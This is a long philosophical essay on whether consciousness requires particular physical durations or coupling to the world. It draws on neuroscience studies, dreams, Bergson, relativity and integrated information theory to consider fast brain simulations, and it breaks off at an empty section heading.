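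Over a lifetime, the brain adapts to the statistical regularities of the body and the world. Northoff and Huang believe this adaptation provides the background against which any particular content stands out. *As without, so within* (2023) also describes the environment as the background of experience, and includes signals from inside the body among the things the brain aligns with.

These distinctions matter for a fast simulation that can't follow live speech. If alignment is a condition of content, the simulation won't hear the speech as speech, but it might still be conscious of something else, such as its own thoughts. A defender of the world-coupling view can conclude that it has no experience at all only by relying on lifelong alignment and arguing that there can be no conscious content without a world in the background.

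### Timescales shared between speech and the brain

Kumar, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *From Speech Semantics to Brain Activity*, tested whether the brain's timescales follow those of speech. They used brain scans of 182 people, aged 22 to 35, taken while they watched about 15 minutes of Hollywood film clips. The scanner recorded blood flow once per second.

The researchers transcribed the dialogue and turned it into two series of numbers. One, from a language model, measured how similar neighbouring stretches of dialogue were in meaning. The other, from a lexical database, measured how abstract or concrete the words were. They then moved a 60-second window through the film in one-second steps. At each step they calculated the autocorrelation window of both speech series and of the brain signal, using the lag at which the autocorrelation first reached zero. The autocorrelation windows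 of the speech series varied between roughly 0 and 20 seconds over the film.

They examined three brain regions in detail: the primary auditory cortex, an auditory association area and a language area further from the senses. In all three, the length of the autocorrelation window varied more during the film than at rest. To find out whether speech was driving these changes, they calculated the transfer entropy, T, from speech to brain:

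T = H(brain now | brain earlier) − H(brain now | brain earlier, speech earlier)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the brain's present timescale once the terms after the vertical bar are known. T is above zero if the brain's past and the earlier timescale of the speech together predict the brain's present timescale better than the brain's past does alone.

The researchers compared T with its values in 1,000 versions of the data in which they had shuffled blocks of the brain signal. For sentence similarity, T was significant in all three regions (p < 0.001). For word abstractness, it was significant in the two auditory regions (p < 0.001) and the language area (p < 0.01). The researchers found no significant transfer from brain to speech, from shuffled speech to brain, or between the raw speech series and the raw brain signal. They concluded that timescales are key to the transfer.

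That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that blood flow responds over about ten seconds, which may have hidden any transfer between the raw signals. They would have preferred a window of 5 to 8 seconds, since a minute of film contains many sentences. Neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds, so the film provides only about fifteen separate minutes of data, and everyone watched the same film. The analysis didn't separate the dialogue from the music and images that changed along with it. The study is evidence that the brain's timescales follow those of its input, but because all the participants were awake, it can't show whether consciousness depends on that alignment.

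An anaesthesia experiment bears more directly on consciousness. In *Scale-free dynamics in the core-periphery topography and task alignment decline*, Klar, Çatal and colleagues (2023) scanned 13 people at rest and during a task whose trials came about 16 to 26 seconds apart. They measured the power-law exponent of brain activity, which is higher when slow fluctuations are stronger relative to fast ones. When people were awake, the exponent in the regions furthest from the senses rose from 0.63 at rest to 0.70 during the task, a shift towards the slow rhythm of the trials. Under deep propofol anaesthesia, it was close to zero both at rest and during the task.

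Klar and colleagues interpret this as a loss of alignment. But deep anaesthesia also severely reduces the brain's response to any stimulus, so the loss of alignment may have been a result of losing consciousness rather than its cause. Light sedation didn't clearly separate alignment from consciousness. The exponent rose from 0.59 to 0.69, at least as much as in the awake state, but it varied too much between people for the rise to be statistically significant.

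### Matching in seconds or in form

Neither experiment required the brain's timescales to equal those of the input. Transfer entropy depends on whether two quantities change together. If the autocorrelation windows of speech last 4, 8 and 6 seconds in successive parts of a film, and those of the brain last 2, 4 and 3 seconds, the speech predicts the brain's timescale as well as if the two were equal. The result for film dialogue is therefore compatible with a match in form as well as in seconds.

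The idea that the brain and the world share a scale-free structure supports relative timing more directly. A scale-free process has no typical duration, and its slow and fast fluctuations follow the same statistical pattern. Golesorkhi and colleagues compare the brain and its environment to Russian dolls, with the "same shape, different size". In this comparison, a brain running ten times faster would be a smaller doll of the same shape, which would still fit inside the larger one.

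The power-law exponent, β, supports this reading because it stays the same at every speed. Speeding a signal up by a factor s can change only the height of its spectrum, because it multiplies the power at each frequency by s^(β−1). With the awake resting exponent of 0.63, a tenfold increase in speed lowers the power to about 43 percent. If β is exactly 1, as in pink noise, the height also stays the same, so the spectrum is identical at every speed. If matching the world means having the same slope, a simulation running ten times as fast as the original brain matches the physical world equally well.

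However, real environments also contain events with typical durations. Hearts beat about once a second, and people produce several syllables in that time. Northoff and Huang's definition of the brain's time also favours clock time, because it uses particular frequency ranges, which they distinguish from the higher frequencies of ultrasound and the lower ones of seismic waves.

The two readings differ for the task used by Klar and colleagues, in which trials came 16 to 26 seconds apart. A simulation at s = 10 would receive a trial every 160 to 260 model seconds, but the fluctuations they analysed have cycles of only 10 to 100 seconds. The simulation could have the same spectral slope as the awake brain and still receive the task's rhythm outside the range in which the brain followed it.

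These researchers' proposals for artificial agents also suggest that no particular number of seconds is essential. Golesorkhi and colleagues recommend giving such agents a hierarchy of timescales that forms a small-scale model of their own environment and adapts as that environment changes. *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents* (Northoff, Fraser and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that would predict wildfires by following processes too slow for people to perceive, such as a temperature pattern in the Indian Ocean whose extremes used to occur about every 20 years.

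They expressly don't ask whether such an agent would be conscious, so their proposal doesn't test the world-coupling view. But they take the right timescales to be those of the environment the agent has to act in, even when humans don't have those timescales. By the same reasoning, a brain whose whole environment runs ten times faster should have timescales a tenth as long in clock time.

### Three kinds of coupling

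The claim that a conscious system's timing must match the outside world can refer to three different requirements:

- Physical coupling: the system now exchanges signals with the physical world at a matching pace.
- Environmental coupling: the system now exchanges signals at a matching pace with some environment, which may be physical or simulated.
- Past coupling: the system's timescales developed through an earlier exchange with an environment, even if it is now cut off.

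The pace matches if the brain and its world have the same speed factor, which is 1 for the physical world. A simulated person at s = 10 can therefore catch a ball in a simulated house that also runs at s = 10. The ball is in the air for one model second, the person sees it and reaches out, and the hand's new position affects where the ball goes next. This takes a tenth of a second by the laboratory clock. If the simulation includes a body, a heart that beats once per model second beats ten times per clock second, and the brain's response to each beat takes up the same fraction of the interval between beats as in a living person.

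This arrangement fully meets the requirement of environmental coupling but not that of physical coupling. For example, the person in the house would not hear someone knock on the laboratory door.

| Case | Physical coupling | Environmental coupling | Past coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of a person's brain at s = 10, with a live speaker | Mismatched | Mismatched | Inherited from the original |
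| The same copy in a simulated house at s = 10 | No | Yes | Inherited from the original |
| Dreaming person | Weak | Weak, unless the dream counts as an environment | Yes |
| Newly designed brain that has never received input | No | No | No |

Someone who insists on physical coupling could object that the simulated house is just more computation, with no real ball or door. But suppose a simulated brain at s = 1 controls a robot in a real room, and engineers then replace the room and the robot with a simulation that returns exactly the same signals. If physical coupling were necessary for consciousness, the person's experience would end at the switch, even though the brain would go through the same states as it would have in the real room.

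After the switch, the person no longer sees a real table and may have false beliefs about where they are. This changes what the experience is about, but a person can still have an experience while being wrong about its cause.

Northoff and Huang could reply that replacing the room replaces part of the conscious process, because they claim that consciousness extends beyond the brain and includes the world. However, the simulated room plays the same causal role at the same relative pace, so their objection would have to be that simulated things can't be part of a conscious process. That objection would apply equally at s = 1, so it doesn't support a requirement about speed.

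### Dreams and ketamine

Dreaming is the most familiar evidence against physical coupling. A dreamer can take part in a conversation while lying in a silent room, where there is no external speech rhythm for the brain to match.

Sleepers keep some contact with the physical world. The sound of an alarm clock can become part of a dream, and the brain still receives signals from the body. Northoff and Huang describe recordings in which brain rhythms of 2 to 6 hertz were locked to the heartbeat. The locking weakened in non-REM sleep, but in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when dreams are most vivid, it resembled the waking pattern. A defender of physical coupling could therefore say that the body is the part of the physical world that matters, and that dreamers remain coupled to it.

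This reply keeps the requirement but drops most of its content, since timing no longer has to match speech or anything else outside the body. Non-REM sleep is also a problem for it, because people woken from this stage often report dreams too, even though their brain rhythms follow the heartbeat less closely. A better test would compare how closely the rhythms follow the heartbeat just before awakenings with and without a dream report. Even if this locking predicted dreams, that would not settle whether a simulated heart running at the brain's speed could play the same role.

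Northoff and Scalabrini (2023) apply the temporo-spatial theory to dreams in *Topographic-dynamic reorganisation model of dreams (TRoD)*. They argue that the brain's timescales lengthen during dreaming and lie between those of wakefulness and deeper non-REM sleep. In their view, this changes how the brain frames inputs from inside and outside the body, which helps to explain why dreams, though still conscious experiences, are often bizarre and self-centred.

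Ketamine can disconnect people from their surroundings even more thoroughly than sleep. In a 2015 study by Simone Sarasso and colleagues, *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, 18 healthy volunteers each received one of the three anaesthetics and became unresponsive. On waking, those given propofol or xenon reported no experiences, while those given ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings.

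People might have formed these memories while recovering from the drug. However, the researchers had also stimulated each volunteer's cortex with magnetic pulses during the unresponsive period. The electrical response was complex under ketamine, as in wakefulness, but much simpler under the other drugs. Huang cites separate evidence from brain scans, in which propofol disrupted the gradual progression from sensory regions to regions involved in abstract thought more than ketamine did. He suggests ketamine may partly preserve dream-like inner awareness.

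Dreams also create a difficulty for environmental coupling. A defender could say that the dream itself is the environment, with one part of the brain supplying the events to which another part aligns. The theory allows for this, because Golesorkhi and colleagues describe spontaneous changes in brain activity as "neuronal input" and link them to mind-wandering and hallucinated voices.

But if a dream counts as an environment, then activity in the same brain can be an environment, and a simulated brain can generate its own at any speed. The timing requirement then applies only to the relative speeds of processes inside the brain, as on the relative-timing view. If a dream doesn't count, dreamers are conscious with little or no coupling to an environment. Either way, consciousness doesn't require a separate environment that keeps pace with the brain, unless the faint signals that still reach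 a sleeper are enough to provide the required coupling.

### Timing actions in lucid dreams

Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming, and some can carry out a task agreed on before sleep and mark its beginning and end by looking left and right in a set pattern. The muscles that move the eyes are not paralyzed during REM sleep, so electrodes near the eyes can record these signals, and researchers can measure how long a dreamed action takes in clock time.

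Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl used this method in *Time Required for Motor Activity in Lucid Dreams* (2004), a study of five experienced lucid dreamers. Counting took about as long in dreams as it did awake, but squats took roughly 40 percent longer. In *Time for actions in lucid dreams* (2014), Erlacher and colleagues asked lucid dreamers to count to 10, 20 or 30, walk the same number of steps, or perform a gymnastics routine. Overall, the tasks took longer in dreams than they did awake.

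Dreamed actions therefore keep roughly their waking pace, although no real floor or falling body regulates them. This suggests that the brain sets much of their timing. But it doesn't show that consciousness needs this pace in clock time, because the living tissue of a dreaming brain works at much the same speed as it does in waking.

The slower squats are more informative. If sleep slowed every process by the same factor, counting should have taken 40 percent longer too. Erlacher and colleagues suggest slower neural processing in REM sleep and the lack of feedback from the muscles as possible causes. The lack of feedback would explain why movement slowed more than counting in the 2004 study. It would also mean that weaker coupling to the body had distorted the dream's timing while the dreamer remained conscious.

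These studies involved small numbers of unusually skilled dreamers, and the signals measure how long an action took, not how long it felt. Lucid dreamers also send messages to the outside world, which ordinary dreamers don't. Still, the experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that the timing of conscious activity must closely match the timing of the body's real movements.

### Isolated cortex

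A dreaming brain is still connected to the body, so it can't show whether consciousness could survive without that connection. In 2020, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini considered this question in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* An island of awareness would be a conscious system that receives no sensory input from the world or the body and can't express itself through behaviour. Their possible examples include brains kept active outside the body, brain tissue grown from stem cells, and surgically disconnected cortex.

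Surgeons perform the last procedure, called hemispherotomy, on some children with severe epilepsy. They cut the connections between the diseased half of the cortex and the rest of the brain but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child remains conscious and can speak, using the other hemisphere. The isolated hemisphere can't report anything, so its electrical activity is the main evidence about its state.

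Michele Colombo and colleagues recorded that activity in ten children for *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (2025). While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and it still did so months or years after surgery. These waves make rich waking or dream-like experience in the isolated hemisphere unlikely, although the researchers don't rule out awareness.

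The operation cuts the cortex off from sensory input, but it also removes the signals from deeper brain structures that keep the cortex awake. The apparently unconscious state that followed therefore does not clearly support the world-coupling view. In REM sleep, the cortex receives little from the outside world but is still activated from within, and people have vivid experiences as they dream. The slow waves may therefore result from the loss of internal activation and have little to do with the loss of contact with the world. The children's long history of epilepsy also makes it harder to generalize from the result.

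The recordings weaken one argument against the world-coupling view. Isolated cortex is not an established case of consciousness without coupling, so the argument has to rely mostly on dreams and ketamine.

### Timescales kept from earlier coupling

The best reply to the evidence from dreams is that the world has already shaped the dreaming brain. Over years of hearing speech, moving a body and watching things fall, the brain has acquired suitable timescales, and it keeps them when the input stops. A person can dream of a conversation with normal syllables because the brain has learned the timing of speech.

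This reply fits the theory well. Huang writes that alignment across the lifespan allows an organism to model its relationship with the world. Northoff and colleagues likewise include in alignment the way an agent's cultural and evolutionary context shapes its inner structure over the long term, and they point out that current artificial agents lack this. The reply also explains why a brief loss of input needn't end experience.

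It concedes, however, that neither physical nor environmental coupling is necessary at the time of the experience. A mismatch between a simulation's timing and the laboratory's therefore can't alone rule out consciousness. The relevant factor is the lasting effect of earlier coupling on the system.

Earlier coupling with the outside world shapes a brain's synaptic strengths, its wiring and the time constants of its cells. An accurate simulation of an adult brain copies all of these. At s = 10, each duration is a tenth as long by the clock, but the simulation keeps the learned proportions between a syllable and a sentence, or between a heartbeat and a breath. Its timing would still match a world sped up by the same factor. If retaining these proportions is what keeps a dreamer conscious, the fast copy retains them too.

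A defender could say that the retained durations must also be correct in seconds. But the timescales in a dream are not exactly those of waking life, as Northoff and Scalabrini argue and the slow squats also suggest. The defender would have to say how large a difference is allowed, and why a brain that no longer interacts with the world should have to match the world's timing in seconds. A reason based only on how long the brain's own activity lasts would belong to the physical-duration view.

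One could instead require the physical system itself to have gone through the earlier coupling. The original brain would then qualify and its copy would not, even at s = 1. But the past can affect what a system does now only through traces that exist now, and the copy has the same traces in its organization. This version makes consciousness depend on a difference in history that has no effect on how the two systems work now, and it sets no condition on speed.

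Past coupling matters more for a brain that engineers design from scratch. It has no earlier life from which to inherit its timescales, so a defender could deny that it is conscious until it has spent time in an environment. The engineers could let it grow up in a simulated world, where twenty model years would take a little over a week at s = 1,000. If only a physical childhood counts, the defender again has to explain what the physical world contributes that a simulated one with the same relative timing can't. If a simulated childhood is enough, the requirement is about how a mind acquires its timescales and doesn't limit how fast it can run.

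## The view that physical duration itself matters

A person could accept that a simulated childhood gives a brain all the timescales it needs and still doubt that the brain is conscious at s = 1,000. Its processes might end too quickly for any experience to occur. It might also fail to be conscious because a computer calculates its states one after another, while a living brain changes continuously.

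The physical-duration view covers two claims that people often treat as one. The particular-durations claim is that consciousness requires processes of a certain length in seconds. The continuous-flow claim is that it requires a process that unfolds continuously in physical time, at whatever rate. A digital simulation at s = 1 takes two seconds to cover its two-second window, but it does so in small steps. The analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 runs continuously, but a thousand times faster than the brain. If engineers could copy a whole brain in each of these ways, the particular-durations claim would rule out consciousness in the analogue copy, while the continuous-flow claim would rule it out in the digital one.

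| System | Keeps the brain's durations in seconds | Unfolds continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Yes | Yes |
| Digital copy at s = 1 | Yes | No |
| Analogue copy at s = 1,000 | No | Yes |
| Digital copy at s = 1,000 | No | No |

### Bergson's doubled universe

The French philosopher Henri Bergson gave the classic argument that physics leaves out something about time that conscious beings experience. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), he imagines a demon that makes every movement in the universe twice as fast. Astronomers wouldn't have to change their equations, because the symbol t only stands for a count of coincidences, such as a planet reaching a certain point as a clock hand reaches a certain mark. The demon halves the intervals between coincidences, but the intervals never appear in the calculations. Bergson thinks people would still sense the change, even if they couldn't measure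 it, because they live through the intervals and would accumulate less experience than usual between sunrise and sunset.

He is right about the equations. A planet that follows the same orbit at twice the speed needs four times the acceleration, so someone with an unaffected clock would conclude that gravity had become four times as strong. But the demon has sped up every clock too, so a day still measures 24 hours and every measurement of gravity gives the same result as before.

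Bergson exempted consciousness because of his theory of duration, or lived time, in which each state runs into the next and no one can lay them side by side and count them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson (1859-1941)*, he believed philosophers misstated their problems by posing them in terms of space and quantity instead of time and quality. An astronomer can compress centuries of planetary motion into a short calculation without losing anything, but Bergson argued that a feeling lasting half as many days is a different feeling, because it lacks thousands of impressions that would have changed it. He used this to argue against determinism, claiming that no one could know in advance exactly what a person will decide without living through everything that leads up to the decision.

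The standard reply is that the demon's order applies to brains too. Neurons fire and memories form twice as fast, so a person has as many thoughts between sunrise and sunset as before. They couldn't notice the change, just as the simulated person couldn't notice when an operator raised their speed. Bergson could avoid this reply only if consciousness kept its own pace while the brain sped up. He accepted this because he didn't regard mental states as movements of matter, but anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain has no reason to agree.

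His example of the shortened feeling has a similar weakness. A fast simulation resembles someone who grieves at double speed and has all the usual impressions in half the time, rather than someone whose grief ends after half the usual number of days and who misses many of those impressions.

Another common reply is that the doubled universe wouldn't differ from the original, since there is nothing outside it to compare its speed with. That reply doesn't apply to simulations, because the laboratory clock keeps its old rate when an operator raises the speed from s = 1 to s = 10. The speedup is therefore a real physical difference, and the dispute is over whether it affects experience.

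Bergson's account of states that merge into one another is closer to the continuous-flow claim, and it counts against any machine that produces its states one by one, however fast it runs. He doesn't make the particular-durations claim. The people in his doubled universe remain conscious, and he denies that seconds can measure lived time.

### Time in brains and in algorithms

The recent case for physical time comes from biology. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness is probably a property of living systems alone. Part of his argument is that digital computers perform Turing computations, which transform strings of symbols by fixed rules, and that only the order of the steps matters in such computations. He adds in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the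 computation.

For a living thing, time is "physical, continuous and inescapable". A cell decays unless it keeps rebuilding itself fast enough to keep up with damage. Seth connects this with consciousness through predictive processing, the theory that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. On his account, moods and emotions come from the brain's guesses about the state of the body, which it uses to keep the body alive. He traces the same kind of regulation down to the metabolism of single cells. He also appeals to the way experience seems to flow rather than jump from state to state.

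The fact that experience seems continuous is weak evidence about the underlying process. A digital recording of a cello sounds smooth, even though it consists of tens of thousands of separate samples per second. An experience of continuity could likewise depend on a process with very short, separate steps.

The argument from decay is better, but it doesn't establish a required duration in seconds. An organism whose chemistry ran ten times as fast would wear out and repair itself ten times as fast, and would be just as alive. Seth allows for life that isn't based on carbon, and he thinks analogue machines may come closer to consciousness than digital ones. He makes the continuous-flow claim and a further claim about life.

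Published commentaries on Seth's article challenge both parts. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake. Without predictive processing, Seth loses his main link between a cell's race against decay and what a person feels. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Continuity in time is not unique to them, since rivers and pendulums also have it.

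Computer hardware also changes continuously. The voltage across a transistor passes through every value between low and high, but the machine's design makes the intermediate values irrelevant to the result. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accordingly describes digital computation as discrete and clocked, with each level hiding the details of the one beneath. The continuous-flow claim therefore has to be that consciousness depends on what the continuous changes do, not just on their occurring somewhere in the machine.

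The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru conclude in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* that for a brain "computational time is physical time", whereas a digital machine only approximates continuity. They do not specify a duration. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they list three features of the brain's way of computing. It mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Its levels, from ion channels to the whole brain, depend on one another too closely to separate. Its limited energy supply also shapes what it computes. They expect that new kinds of hardware could have all three features.

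They don't yet explain why consciousness should need these features. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes this objection. It acknowledges that they appeal to the unity and temporal coherence of experience, but points out that hybrid dynamics may just be how biology happens to produce consciousness. A passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* calls the features essential to "the brain's mode of computation", which could be true even if other modes of computation also supported experience.

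Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) make the same point about continuity in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*. One suggested reason why continuity matters is that tiny differences grow in a chaotic system, so a computer that rounds its numbers soon departs from the path the continuous system would have taken. But the weather is chaotic too, and digital models still capture how storms form and how large they grow, because rounding changes the path without changing the general pattern of behaviour. Someone who thinks chaos matters for consciousness has to say which feature of chaos the computer misses, and then show that people lose consciousness when that feature is absent.

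The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano is sometimes grouped with supporters of this view, but his claims are different. In the interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he describes timing as a universal property of neural circuits. His laboratory kept slices of brain tissue alive and trained them with pulses of light, and the slices learned to predict when the pulses would come. This shows that a small piece of tissue can measure intervals, but it isn't evidence that the tissue is conscious.

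Buonomano also believes that time really flows and that only the present exists, partly because brains evolved to make sense of the physical world and we perceive time as flowing. He agrees with the physicist Carlo Rovelli that there is no strong empirical evidence either way. He infers a claim about physics from our experience, which doesn't set a requirement for consciousness, and if time does flow, it flows for both fast and slow computers.

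### Fields, diffusion and metabolism at ten times the speed

Writers who take a biological view of consciousness often point out that an algorithm leaves out electric fields, chemical diffusion and energy use. Each relates to time differently, as an engineer would find when trying to make a physical brain run at s = 10.

Diffusion is the simplest case. A diffusing molecule takes a time of about L²/2D to cover a distance L, where D is its diffusion coefficient. With D at 0.5 square micrometres per millisecond, a plausible value for a small signalling molecule, 10 micrometres takes about 100 milliseconds. In a brain running ten times faster, the molecule must arrive in 10 milliseconds. If D can't change, the distance must shrink to 3.2 micrometres. But if the whole brain shrinks by the same factor, nerve signals travelling at their old speed arrive only 3.2 times sooner, so they are late relative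 to the chemical signals. Seth's example of a diffusing chemical is nitric oxide, which passes through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places.

Speeding up neurons tenfold strengthens the electric fields they create. Ten times as much current has to cross a cell membrane to take it through the same voltages in a tenth of the time. That current spreads through the fluid outside the cell and creates the field that reaches other neurons. The field becomes ten times as strong while the membrane voltages stay the same, unless the fluid is also made ten times as conductive. Neurons that the field had barely affected might now fire because of it.

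Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, makes the fullest case that such fields matter. Large-scale rhythms consist of charged particles moving back and forth across billions of membranes, and they influence when neurons fire. He suspects that they help unify experience, though he admits that many neuroscientists regard them as by-products. In one line of research he describes, people did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronous. He argues that a computer doesn't have these rhythms just because its program represents them.

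Metabolism also limits how much power a brain can use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at ten times the speed and the same energy per spike it would use about 200, and the blood would have to deliver fuel and remove heat ten times as quickly. Some spikes also seem to prevent a build-up of damaging by-products, according to research that Seth cites, and chemistry sets the rate at which these by-products accumulate. Milinkovic and Aru reject the idea that more energy would simply make the same computation run faster. Energy limits also affect the nervous system's design. For example, some neurons send graded voltages instead of spikes, which can carry more information per second using less energy.

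A physical brain can't speed up uniformly unless someone alters its materials. If diffusion lags while the spikes speed up, the ratios between the brain's processes change, so the relative-timing view also predicts that experience may change or disappear. The obstacle to uniform speed-up therefore doesn't favour the physical-duration view.

This problem doesn't arise in a digital simulation, because diffusion, electric fields and metabolism are all part of the program and speed up together. The simulation lacks real ion flows, but it also lacks them at s = 1, when it keeps time with a living brain. Godfrey-Smith's objection to simulated rhythms would therefore apply equally at any speed.

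The remaining case is an analogue copy in which the engineer has adjusted every material so that all the ratios stay the same at s = 10. It has real currents, real fields and a continuous flow. Seth or Milinkovic and Aru might still object to its chemistry or its way of using energy, but nothing they write about time counts against it. The only claim about time that does is the particular-durations claim.

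### What could make one number of seconds special

An older talk by Godfrey-Smith, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), comes closest to giving a reason why physical duration matters. He objects that functionalists ignore timing, as though a brain were like a word processor that runs faster on one machine than another. He thinks that how long a process takes is part of what it does. In his view, if the process behind an experience lasts a millisecond longer in a copy, the experience differs very slightly too.

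An opponent of the gradual-change argument can use this to reply that each small increase in speed makes a small difference to experience, and that the differences add up. But Godfrey-Smith describes a difference in length, and a shorter experience is still an experience, even if its clock duration affects how much pain it contains. To conclude that a fast enough system has no experience at all, a theorist has to name a minimum duration and explain why experience requires it.

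Physics offers no obvious candidate for a duration that is special to consciousness. The second is a human unit, which scientists now define as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a caesium atom. The natural durations of atomic physics are many orders of magnitude shorter than a tenth of a second, so a special duration for consciousness would presumably be a new constant of nature.

The view would also involve a coincidence. Ion channels, the size of animals and the speed of predators explain why neurons work over milliseconds and percepts over tenths of a second. If experience needed, say, at least 50 milliseconds, brains would have met that condition by luck. Natural selection couldn't have favoured the right duration for the sake of consciousness, because a creature whose whole world ran faster would behave the same way without being conscious. A defender can answer that only creatures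 that meet the condition can notice the coincidence. This makes the coincidence less surprising to them, but doesn't make it any more likely that experience has a minimum duration.

One theory does derive a duration from physics. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose propose that a conscious event occurs when a quantum state in the brain collapses, after a time of roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is a gravitational energy that depends on how much matter is involved and how it is arranged. Seth notes that quantum theories of consciousness have long been controversial. Even if this one is correct, it doesn't pick out a single duration, since doubling E halves the time. An artificial system with ten times the E of a brain could have conscious events ten times as fast.

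Brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles per second accompanies attention in flies, and Godfrey-Smith points out that the same range is important in humans. This similarity between such different animals could mean that the frequency itself matters, but flies and humans also share the basic machinery of ion channels and membranes, which may set the frequency in both. Animals whose rhythms change with temperature provide a better test.

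A defender could instead compare consciousness to red light, which has a frequency of about 430 trillion cycles per second. Light at ten times that frequency is ultraviolet, not red. Experience might similarly be identical to a physical process with a definite speed. But red light and ultraviolet have different effects only on matter whose own frequencies stay the same. If every atom and every pigment in the eye sped up tenfold along with the light, the new light would do everything the old light did. The light's absolute frequency matters because of its ratio to the frequencies of matter that hasn't changed. In a closed simulation, everything the brain interacts with changes speed along with it, so these ratios stay the same.

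None of this rules out a special duration. Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish between claims that biology changes how a system processes information and claims that it matters even when the processing is the same. They consider the second kind untestable, because every test of consciousness ultimately relies on behaviour, and the behaviour would be identical. The same distinction applies to the claim that particular durations matter. If changing the speed alters the processing, defenders of the claim can say how and look for the effect. They may also be right that duration matters when nothing but the speed changes, but no experiment on a copy that differs only in speed could show it.

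### Whose clock counts

Relativity seems to refute this view. If an astronaut travels at a steady 99.5 percent of the speed of light, everything aboard runs about ten times slower than normal by Earth's clocks. Her two-second integration window then takes about 20 seconds, as it would in a simulation at s = 0.1. Yet nobody thinks she would lose consciousness or feel anything unusual. If stretching her brain's processes tenfold makes no difference, the number of seconds can't matter.

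The mistake lies in using Earth's clocks. Proper time is the time shown by a clock that travels with the system. For a clock moving at a constant speed v it is

proper time = time on Earth × √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 99.5 percent of c the square root is about 0.1, so the 20 seconds on Earth are two seconds of proper time. The clock on the astronaut's wall shows two seconds, and so does her wristwatch. Molecules in her brain diffuse at their usual rate by those clocks, and her neurons use energy at the usual rate. Someone who believes that consciousness needs a two-second window can say that she has one.

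The relative-timing view leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that all the ratios in her brain are intact. The case of time dilation therefore doesn't favor either view. A slow simulation differs because the clock beside the computer doesn't slow down. It shows 20 seconds for each two-second window, so the simulation's proper durations are ten times as long as the brain's.

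If a computer on the spaceship simulates a brain at s = 10 by the ship's clock, the simulation runs in real time by Earth's clocks, with a window of two seconds. The window's proper duration is only 0.2 seconds. If the particular-durations claim used Earth's clocks, the simulation would meet the requirement and the astronaut would not. Observers moving at other speeds would measure other durations, so whether either of them was conscious would depend on who was measuring. Proper time avoids this because all observers agree on how much time the ship's clock records between two events on board.

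Bergson recognised part of this in his later book on relativity, *Duration and Simultaneity*, which calls it an illusion to conclude that a faster traveller experiences slower time (Shores 2009, *Time's Universal Intensity*). Each of two physicists in relative motion lives through time at the normal rate and attributes the slowing to the other. Commentators usually take Bergson to have also denied that a traveller could return younger than a twin who stayed at home. The evidence is against that view, because atomic clocks flown around the world have returned showing different times from clocks on the ground.

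Proper time belongs to a path through space, so a system spread over a large region has no single proper time. This hardly matters for a brain. A clock at the top of the head runs faster than one 10 centimetres lower, because gravity also slows clocks, but the difference over an 80-year life is about 30 billionths of a second. Anyone who requires an exact duration would find it harder to say which part's proper time counts in a mind whose parts orbited at different heights.

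Relativity helps the physical-duration view in one way, by showing that the length of a process can be an objective fact, independent of who observes it. A critic can still ask why that fact should matter to experience. If a brain process lasts two seconds of proper time, a caesium clock beside it would go through about 18 billion cycles, but the brain works the same way whether or not the clock is there.

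## How integrated information theory finds the timescale of a conscious system

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's causal power over itself. The relevant timescale is the one at which that power is greatest, so it can differ from one system to another, and no particular number of seconds is special.

### Causal power and its maximum

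Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they believe every experience has and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. One of these features is definiteness, which covers an experience's speed as well as its content. They argue that a person having an experience that lasts about a tenth of a second isn't also having one that lasts a microsecond or one that lasts an hour.

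The theory's measure of causal power is integrated information, φ (phi). To calculate it, a researcher treats the system as a set of units that are each on or off, and makes a table of the probability of each next state given each current state. *Integrated information theory* (2026) explains that φ depends on how much information the system's current state carries about its state one step earlier and one step later, beyond what the separate parts carry. The researcher divides the system where this makes the least difference and measures the information lost. Dividing a system of two light switches in different houses loses no information, so its φ is zero. A related quantity, Φ, measures how much experience a system has.

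A set of units is conscious only if its φ is higher than that of every set that overlaps with it. Two people in conversation form a system with some φ, but each brain has far more, so there are two experiences and no third one for the pair. The same rule applies to durations. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a researcher could describe neurons as changing state over microseconds, milliseconds, seconds or minutes, and the timescale of the conscious system is the one that gives the highest φ.

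### Comparing one step with two

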